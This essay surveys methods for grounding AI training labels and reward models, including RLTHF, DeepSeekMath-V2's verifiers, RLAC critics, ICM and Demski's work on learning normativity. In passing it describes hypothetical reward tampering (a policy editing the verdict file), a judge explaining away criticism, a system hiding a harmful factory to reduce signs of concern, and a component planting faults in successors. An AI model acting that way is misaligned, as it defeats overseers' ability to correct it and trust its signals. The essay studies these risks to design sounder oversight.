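Without anchor labels, correcting a judge for a well-known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on one set of summaries, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%, because people also tended to score longer summaries higher. A few human labels would have revealed that length was partly a sign of quality. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead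 builds the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong outputs into the estimate. These rates can vary between kinds of output, which helps if a judge is reliable on short contracts but not on long ones.

### Sending the hardest comparisons to people

A developer who can pay for a few thousand human labels may do better to choose which pairs people label than to pick them at random. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to choose them. GPT-4o labelled every pair in a preference dataset, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then calculated how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice above the other response. A large lead suggests that the label fits the general pattern, while a small or negative lead suggests that GPT-4o may have got the pair wrong.

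The researchers reversed the labels with the most negative leads without human review, and people labelled the pairs ranked next to these. The researchers then trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels with larger leads. After several rounds on a random quarter of the data, they used the latest reward model to label the whole dataset and trained a policy on it.

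People labeled 6% of the pairs in a dialogue dataset and 7% of those in a summary dataset. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against its starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
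| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Policies trained on the selected labels did better than those trained on a fully human-labelled dataset, perhaps because the procedure also removed noisy human labels. But a model graded the policies, so human graders might rank them differently. On the dialogue data, a reward model trained on the final labels predicted 91.8% of held-out human choices. When Anthropic collected data of this kind, its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the pairs in this experiment may have been unusually clear-cut.

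In a further test without human labels, the reward model's accuracy stayed near 75% for five rounds on both datasets. With human labels, it reached 87.7% on dialogue and 83.7% on summaries. But when Xu and colleagues added the human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful GPT-4o labels, accuracy was only about 76%, because a few correct labels made little difference among so many wrong ones.

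This method corrects labels that break GPT-4o's usual pattern. If GPT-4o consistently prefers the more confident of two contract summaries, the reward model learns that preference and scores the confident summary well above the other. People check less than 0.1% of the data in that part of the ranking, so they will probably miss the bias. Labels selected for their difficulty also can't serve as the random sample that the corrected average needs, because they make GPT-4o look worse than it is.

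### Refreshing a critic on checkable tasks

Answer keys and tests can also supply anchor labels. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on tasks with and without an automatic check. For open-ended tasks such as research reports, the model served as its own critic, grading its outputs against rubrics. Moonshot updated the critic during training, partly using the model's latest attempts at checkable tasks. It hoped that a critic that improved at mathematics and code would also grade the reports better.

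*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its critic. The critic compares the policy's answers in pairs on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is its share of wins. Training adds criteria at regular intervals, with half the weight on the newest and the rest shared among the earlier ones. This makes the reward easier to learn from, but any misjudgement by the original model can persist throughout training.

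Training a critic on an answer key can reward faulty criticism. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model comments on each step of its reasoning and marks it right or wrong. Nobody has labelled the steps, so the critic's reward depends on whether its verdict on the final answer is correct. A critic could object to a sound step, overlook the real mistake and still earn full reward by correctly concluding that the answer is wrong.

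*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) tries to close this gap by testing whether a critique is useful. The model revises its answer several times using the critique, and the critique's reward is higher when more of the revisions are correct. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a similar test for open-ended writing, where no answer key exists. One of its rewards is 1 if the revision is better than the draft, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. Another model makes that judgement, so the reward is no longer tied to an outside check.

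Checkable tasks can correct a critic that accepts wrong sums or broken programs, and can keep correcting it as the policy changes. They contain no labels for the quality of a report or a letter, so whether they make the critic grade such work more accurately depends on how far its skill on checkable tasks transfers.

### Expert scores for mathematical proofs

Written proofs are right or wrong, but they have no final number to compare with a key, and most are not in a formal language that a program can check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for them. (Zhihong Shao of DeepSeek is not the Shao who led the work on spurious rewards.) They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier lists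 the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians gave $s$, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$.

The verifier could earn this reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing faults. So the mathematicians also graded a sample of its fault lists, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The verifier's reward became its accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade for the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier's grades were used both to reward the verifier and to measure its improvement, so part of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's errors.

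The policy then learned to write proofs and to review its own work. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score for it, and $m$ is the quality of the policy's review. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the policy calls it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the policy describes the flaws accurately.

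As the proofs improved, people took longer to find the remaining faults, so the team automated the labels. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times. If a review reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked several times whether the fault was real. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews supported, or 1 if no review found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automated labels completely replaced human ones. The team reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

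Repeated reviews help when the verifier detects a fault only some of the time. If it has a 20% chance of detecting a particular fault in one review, the chance of detecting it at least once in 16 independent reviews is $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. If the verifier never detects that kind of fault, more reviews don't help, and neither does the meta-verifier, which only checks the faults the verifier reports.

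Mathematicians also graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that the automated labels did not badly misdirect training. The experts' labels had trained the verifier to recognise a rigorous proof and to stop reporting faults that weren't there. But in the last two rounds, only models trained on labels for earlier proofs were available to catch any new kind of error.

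### A critic whose objections get checked

DeepSeek's method used expert labels mostly at the start. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept an outside check throughout training but used it sparingly. The main task was writing short biographies. A biography is fully accurate only if its worst claim is true, so one check is enough if it targets that claim. They trained a critic to find it.

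For each biography, the critic picks out claims that are likely to be false, and an outside validator, FactScore, checks them against Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if a claim is false, and the policy gets it if the claim is true. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the policy removes old ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with eight-sentence biographies.

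| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Reward model, no checks | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

By the end, about one claim in nine was false, so random checks would mostly have confirmed true claims, whereas the critic made each check more informative.

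When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones for the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of true claims was 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. Training the two models against each other therefore did not improve accuracy without the validator's real verdicts. With a frozen critic, the share of true claims reached 82.5%, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning, but the policy achieved this by writing less. The number of true claims per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose to 21.6 with the one that kept learning.

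Wu and colleagues also used the method for programming, where the critic proposes test cases. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 55.1 on a group of coding benchmarks without training, 55.9 after training with a fixed set of tests on about 22,000 problems, and 56.6 after training with this method on 2,000 problems. A frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first but 33.9% after three rounds, because the policy learned to avoid them.

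In this method, a false claim can still earn a reward if the critic misses it, but the critic cannot get a true claim marked down as long as the validator is right. The validator corrects false statements that Wikipedia covers, but not important omissions, a dull style or errors in Wikipedia itself. FactScore also produced the test results, so they would not reveal its mistakes.

### Labels from existing text

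A validator like FactScore looks up claims that a critic has chosen. Documents can also supply rewards directly, and trillions of words of text are available. He and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. One, called RPT, rewards a policy for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text. Another, RLP, has the policy reason before it predicts, and rewards the reasoning for the information it adds:

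$$\log P(\text{next token} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \log P(\text{next token})$$

If the reasoning raises the probability of the true next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. The peer-prediction score in the section on judges has the same form, but its target is another model's answer. In this case the target is text a person wrote, so the policy can't increase its reward by making the same mistakes as a similar model.

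Text can also ground self-play, in which one model sets problems for another to solve. R-Zero, which uses no documents, rewards the problem-setting model most when the solver is only 50% confident, and trains the solver on its own majority votes. Such problems provide a strong training signal, but their majority answers are the least trustworthy.

Suppose instead that one copy of the model reads the contract and writes a question about the notice period, taking the answer from the text. A second copy that has seen many contracts but not this clause could not know the answer, so the question would have to be about something it could work out from the other terms. A reward for matching the text then depends on the contract rather than on the second copy's confidence, though it still depends on the first copy reading the clause correctly. SEAL uses part of this idea. It has a model write its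 own questions and answers about a passage and rewards it for its later performance. Nemotron-CrossThink turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice problems that a program can mark.

Rewards from text correct a policy that predicts the wrong words or gives answers that contradict a document, but they can't correct errors in the document itself or misconceptions that recur in web text.

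### Easy labels for hard tasks

When reliable labels exist only for easy problems, a developer can train a model on those and apply it to hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, a lawyer who can't check thousands of 300-page contracts could label summaries of two-page ones, and a model trained on those labels could then grade summaries of the long ones. Canavan and colleagues cite work by Bao and colleagues in which probes trained on simple factual statements also detected correct answers to harder multiple-choice questions.

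Training on easy problems does not supply the facts needed for the hard ones, so the model must already have those facts or be able to work them out. The easy labels teach it which of its existing distinctions to use, for example "accurate" rather than "well written". This works only if the distinctions give different answers on some of the easy problems. On two-page contracts, the accurate summaries may be exactly the ones a careful reader would accept. Training on those labels would then not teach the model to put accuracy first on long contracts, where a careful reader can be fooled. This may be one reason why easy-to-hard methods did not pass all of the stress tests described earlier.

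### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A hard problem can have an answer that is easy to check. One example is making 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. There are up to 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers with the basic operations and brackets, but anyone can confirm in three steps that $(7 - 8/8) \times 4 = 24$. On problems like this, a model may reliably check answers that it rarely finds.

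He and colleagues tested self-verification, which uses this difference. Training kept improving the policy, without the collapse they had found with every intrinsic reward. They call this preliminary evidence that such methods can get past the limit set by the model's initial confidence.

Checking catches a wrong answer to the number puzzle even when it is the most popular one, because the sum still doesn't come to 24, whereas voting would reinforce the error. If the policy does the arithmetic itself, its mistakes can affect the reward, and it might learn to write answers that it tends to misread. A calculator would prevent this. Checking adds little when it is as hard as the task, or when the model lacks the evidence it needs.

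### Whether the grounding carries over

Training a critic on mathematics and code might make it better at grading essays, because it learns to read closely, follow an argument and notice contradictions, or it might improve the critic only at mathematics and code. Existing tests cover only part of this question.

The DeepSeek team started from the observation that models trained with rewards for correct final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. Skill grounded in one part of mathematics did not reliably carry over to judgement in another. To close the gap, the team needed experts' scores for actual proofs.

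*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its policy proposes ideas for improving machine-learning programs, and normally the only way to learn whether an idea works is to run the program. The researchers trained a critic to predict whether an idea would improve, match or worsen the result, then froze it and used the majority vote of its predictions as the only reward. The policy still learned something useful, most clearly on a graph-generation task. However, the critic was judging the kind of idea it had trained on, and in some of these tests the policy trained for only 40 steps. The result shows that a critic can replace running the program for a while, within one kind of work.

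The stress tests of easy-to-hard methods tried transfer to more distant tasks, with mixed results. Training on number comparisons helped a probe find malicious computer commands, but such methods could not reliably tell matters of opinion from questions with a right answer. Kimi K2's general performance doesn't show whether this kind of transfer works, because the refreshed critic was only one part of its training.

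To test this directly, researchers could take two copies of a critic, refresh one on mathematics and code, and compare both copies' choices between essays or research reports with people's choices. If the two critics disagreed on 15% of pairs, about 670 human labels would be enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in their agreement with people, at two standard errors. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, they would cost about $450. Experts would be the better choice for reports that a layperson can't assess, but they would charge much more.

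## Whether some labels must be beyond correction by the model

The anchor labels in the previous section came from lawyers, mathematicians, Wikipedia and answer keys, and all of these sources are sometimes wrong. When a strong model's answer differs from a label, the model's answer may be the right one. Developers therefore have to decide whether training should ever let the model's answer override the label.

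People who say that a model should not be able to correct some labels may mean that those labels have to be perfect, that they should count for more than the model's judgement whenever the two conflict, or that they should reach the training process by a route the model cannot influence. People often treat these claims as one, but labels outside the model's influence can be valuable even if they are often wrong and deserve less weight than the model's judgement.

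### A fallible lawyer

Suppose a lawyer checks whether contract summaries are accurate and is right 80% of the time. A judge model is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the lawyer's. Only the lawyer is right in $0.80 \times 0.05$, or 4%, of cases, and only the judge is right in $0.20 \times 0.95$, or 19%. When they disagree, the judge is therefore right about 83% of the time, so siding with the lawyer would be a mistake.

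The lawyer's labels are still useful. If the judge's accuracy is $q$, the two agree at a rate of

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

Agreement is 77% at first, and it falls to 65% if training lowers the judge's accuracy to 75%. On 1,000 contracts the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer would easily notice the drop. Comparison with the lawyer can reveal it because the judge cannot affect how the lawyer reads a contract.

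Now suppose the lawyer is right 99% of the time, but the policy can edit the file that stores the verdicts. Once it learns to mark every summary as accurate, the labels no longer contain any information. Persuasive summaries can have a similar effect if the lawyer reads them before the contract.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, study systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such a system may steer its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward is a fact about the environment that the system can discover but not alter. For example, one client may want a one-line summary and another may want every clause covered. A system that chooses which client to ask can give itself the easier task, even if both answer honestly. Drawing the client by lot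 beforehand removes that choice.

### Who chooses the consequences

Silver and Sutton use a historical argument to support rewards based on measured consequences. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that unless a system can test its ideas against the world in a similar way, it will only repeat what people already believe, however sophisticated it is.

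One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The goal was clear because everyone involved wanted valid proofs. For other tasks, they list dozens of things that could be measured, including profit, likes, exam results, energy consumption and pain. Somebody has to decide which to increase and which to reduce.

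Silver and Sutton propose leaving much of this choice to the user. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment, and combine the measurements that suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then be adjusted using the user's reported satisfaction, so that a small amount of human feedback could direct much more learning from measurements.

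Combining measurements into one reward still involves a value judgement. Suppose the reward is one point for each hour of sleep and one for every 1,000 steps. A fitness assistant that wakes the user an hour early for a 3,000-step walk gains a net two points. The sleep tracker and step counter may both be accurate, but neither measures whether the trade was good for the user. The user can complain, but satisfaction is an unreliable measure of benefit because people can enjoy advice that does them little good. OpenAI found the same weakness in thumbs-up ratings.

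Silver and Sutton count the ability to correct a reward as a safety benefit. In their example, people notice that a system is making too many paperclips, and their concern changes the reward before the factories consume the Earth's resources. This works only if people learn about the factories and their concern affects the reward function. A system rewarded for reducing signs of concern could earn as much reward by hiding a factory as by closing it.

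Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of their picture of future AI but "strenuously" disagrees that they already know, even in broad outline, how to make such systems follow commands or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest for questions of fact, where an experiment can correct a belief that every rater shares. For goals, their proposal still relies on human judgement, but people would use it to choose and weight measurements instead of rating outputs.

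### Auditing a label-free method

Wen and colleagues rely on concepts that the model learned in pretraining, but they still give people a role. They propose using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to label which responses better follow a constitution written by people, who would also check that the model interprets it as intended. The model would make every individual judgement, but people would have final authority over what the principles mean.

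Their experiments also relied on information from people, even where the method used no training labels. The table describes the Alpaca task, in which the model decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

| Stage | What the researchers supplied | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,048 training examples, each with a request and two responses | Which judgements the labels covered |
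| Task description | The words "more helpful and harmless" | Which concept the model applied |
| Consistency rule | A and B cannot each be better than the other | Whether every claim could get the same label |
| Search settings | The weight on mutual predictability, lowered if the search was too slow | How readily the search accepted new labels |
| Stopping point | Three passes through the finished labels in fine-tuning | How far the model adapted to them |
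| Final evaluation | The majority of four human labels for each of 933 test examples | What counted as success |

The consistency rule was essential because without it, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. The rule contains no information about any particular response, but someone had to know that it applied.

The final evaluation used up to about 3,700 human labels, more than the 2,048 used to train the comparison model. The evaluation labels did not train the ICM model, and ICM's search could not affect them. They are the only evidence in this experiment that ICM's labels worked better than the crowd's.

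A researcher could find out how much a stage matters by changing it and seeing which labels change. For instance, replacing "more helpful and harmless" with "longer" should produce very different labels for the same responses. In the experiment with the reader who liked poems about the sun, adding one clause to the description would probably have corrected nearly every label. A few words in the description can therefore replace thousands of labels, if the model already understands those words.

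The same audit applies to the comparison methods. A contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe does not indicate which of its two answers means "true", and its accuracy depends on which layer of the model it reads. Wen and colleagues reported its best accuracy over both choices, which can only be found with an answer key. For a model with 80 layers, this is the best of up to 160 results. That gave CCS an advantage, but ICM still did better.

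### Feedback open to reinterpretation

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski rejects the idea of a perfect label. He points out that teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain spelling errors and reward signals can be corrupt. His main example is children learning a language, who hear plenty of mistakes and still learn to speak correctly. Native speakers can usually recognise correct usage but can't state all the rules behind it. Demski treats common usage, corrections and grammar books as good evidence of what is correct, but he doesn't treat any of them as the final standard.

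A system that learned like this would treat each piece of feedback as evidence. In a follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski asks that people be able to say how sure they are and that the system be able to revise its view of what earlier feedback meant. Suppose a system takes a thumbs-up as fairly good evidence that a contract summary is accurate, but later checks show that users reward confident summaries whether or not they are accurate. The system should then reinterpret the old ratings mainly as evidence about tone. Trusting every rating a little less would not be enough, because the errors follow a pattern.

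But a system that can reinterpret its feedback can also explain away criticism. In the earlier example, the lawyer's agreement with the judge fell from 77% to 65%. If the judge interprets this drop itself, it can estimate that its own accuracy is still 95% and that the lawyer's has fallen to 67%, because those accuracies would also produce 65% agreement.

A second lawyer can settle the question. Suppose this lawyer also agrees with the judge 65% of the time. If the two lawyers' mistakes are unrelated, they will agree with each other in 56% of cases if each is right only 67% of the time, and in 68% of cases if each is right 80% of the time. The system can then be allowed to treat either lawyer's labels as possibly wrong, provided that it has to account for both sets and cannot alter them.

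Demski wants people to be able to correct the rules for interpreting feedback as well, the rules for learning those rules, and so on in an infinite regress. People can give explicit feedback at only a few of these levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others. Adding a separate component to oversee the rest does not solve the problem, because nothing oversees that component.

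In a 2021 review written with two colleagues, Jérémy (the only name he signs) considers three ways to stop the regress. A system could learn what people really meant by their feedback, but it would have to learn this from feedback that is itself unreliable. It could apply one principle at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, but then it would need feedback on how to apply that principle. Or a single level could accept feedback about itself. This ends the regress, but the result depends heavily on the system's starting assumptions, and two such systems might reach different conclusions.

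Demski's first attempt used quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted source and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, because the highest score may reflect a mistake in the ranking. With a 10% cutoff, no output can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted source. In Demski's scheme, quantilizers also choose the ranking, the trusted source and the percentage for other quantilizers, until a further round changes nothing.

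As Jérémy notes, Demski concluded that the scheme did not meet his own requirements. The system had a fixed rule for turning feedback into updates, so it could not learn to interpret that feedback better. A harmful component could also plant faults in its successors and disappear before anyone corrected it. The regress objection is therefore serious for a system that has to work out every standard for itself, but less so for a developer who wants to catch errors, since the two lawyers can expose a failing judge without a theory of how to interpret all feedback.

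### Foundations, coherence and contact with the world

Epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, has a regress of its own. If every belief needs support from another belief, the chain of reasons must go on forever, circle back, or stop. Foundationalists hold that it stops at basic beliefs, such as those from perception, whose support does not come from other beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system.

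The isolation objection to coherentism is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly yet have no connection with the world. Moritz Schlick argued in 1934 that, if coherence were the test of truth, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. The policy that learned to give the same answer to every question is a crude example of coherence without that connection.

Laurence BonJour tried to answer the objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He required a coherent system to include beliefs that occur to a person unprompted, such as the belief that there is a cup on the table, and to treat many of them as reliable. The person can reject any one of these beliefs, but new ones keep arriving, so a system that does not match the world will be hard to keep coherent. BonJour later became a foundationalist, but his requirement fits labels that a model can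 question but cannot control.

Foundationalism does not require perfect labels either, since many foundationalists accept that basic beliefs can be wrong. Wilfrid Sellars, a critic of traditional foundationalism, argued in 1956 that science is rational because scientists can question any claim, though not all at once.

In physics, for example, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos in 2011 that seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists doubted the result because it conflicted with much else they knew. The team later found a loose fibre-optic cable, and corrected measurements agreed with the accepted speed limit. Treating the first measurement as beyond correction would have forced physicists to give up relativity, but if they felt free to dismiss any measurement that conflicted with the theory, they could never find out whether it was wrong. They used coherence to decide what to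 check, and inspected the equipment to determine whether the measurement was wrong.

The supervision that Qiu and colleagues find in the pretrained model is connected to the world, but only through data collected before pretraining ended. Searching for coherent labels therefore will not supply newer facts, such as the notice period in a contract signed last week.

The value of agreement also depends on each source being right more often than chance. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that witnesses who are individually unreliable can make a story probable if they tell it independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness is right 60% of the time. If three independent witnesses all confirm the claim, its probability rises to 77%, and ten raise it to 98%. If each witness is right only half the time, ten confirmations leave it at 50%.

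### Grounded labels for values

For moral questions, the best-known method based on coherence is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person adjusts principles and judgements about cases, any of which can be revised, until they fit together. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that greater coherence is no reason to believe a set of judgements unless some of them were credible to begin with. Philosophers also ask whether different people would reach the same equilibrium, and Qiu and colleagues cite recent attempts to study this with simulations.

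It matters who revises a training label. Suppose a client wants a short summary that leaves out nothing important, and these two wishes conflict over a renewal clause. A coherent policy could include the clause or omit it. If the model chooses, the labels may be consistent without reflecting what the client cares about.

A grounded label has to depend on a fact, so we need to say which fact a label about values should follow. Even if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, nobody has an agreed way to measure them. What people endorse is easier to study, but it can mean several things:

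| Label | What it records | How a model could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate choice | What appealed to someone at the time | Confident wording or flattery |
| A verdict after living with the result | Whether the person is glad of the outcome | Changing the person's standards along the way |
| A verdict after hearing reasons and objections | What the person endorses on reflection | Selecting the reasons |
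| A group's decision under agreed rules | A standard that the group accepts | Drafting the options or influencing the discussion |

The immediate choice is the cheapest label and probably the weakest. In Wu's experiment, most participants defended answers they had rejected shortly before. Silver and Sutton's example of the person who ate the cake belongs in the second row, a type of label that works better for cakes than for career advice. The group decision fits Demski's view that norms come from complex negotiation between people, so one person's values may not determine them.

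Researchers could test how well these labels are grounded by asking clients whether they care about renewal clauses, then having a model help them choose between summaries with and without the clause. If 70% of those who care and 40% of those who don't choose the version with the clause, the labels follow the clients' stated priorities, but only loosely. The researchers could then repeat the test with another model. If the 70% falls to 50%, the labels depend partly on which model presents the options.

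Even a labeller's careful choice between two responses may leave out something that matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values. Words such as "cruel" and "dignified" both describe an action and judge it. If a labeller prefers one condolence letter to another, the choice does not show whether the rejected letter was dishonest or unkind. Recording the labeller's reasons would preserve some of this information.

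The paper also argues that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose one of two condolence letters is more honest, the other is kinder, and a reader thinks neither is better overall. If a reward model gives them equal scores, correcting a spelling mistake in the honest letter should raise its score above the kind one's. But the reader may still think neither is better, and no set of scores can represent the reader's judgements both before and after the correction. An accurate label would leave the two letters unranked, and training would have to skip the pair instead of treating it as a tie.
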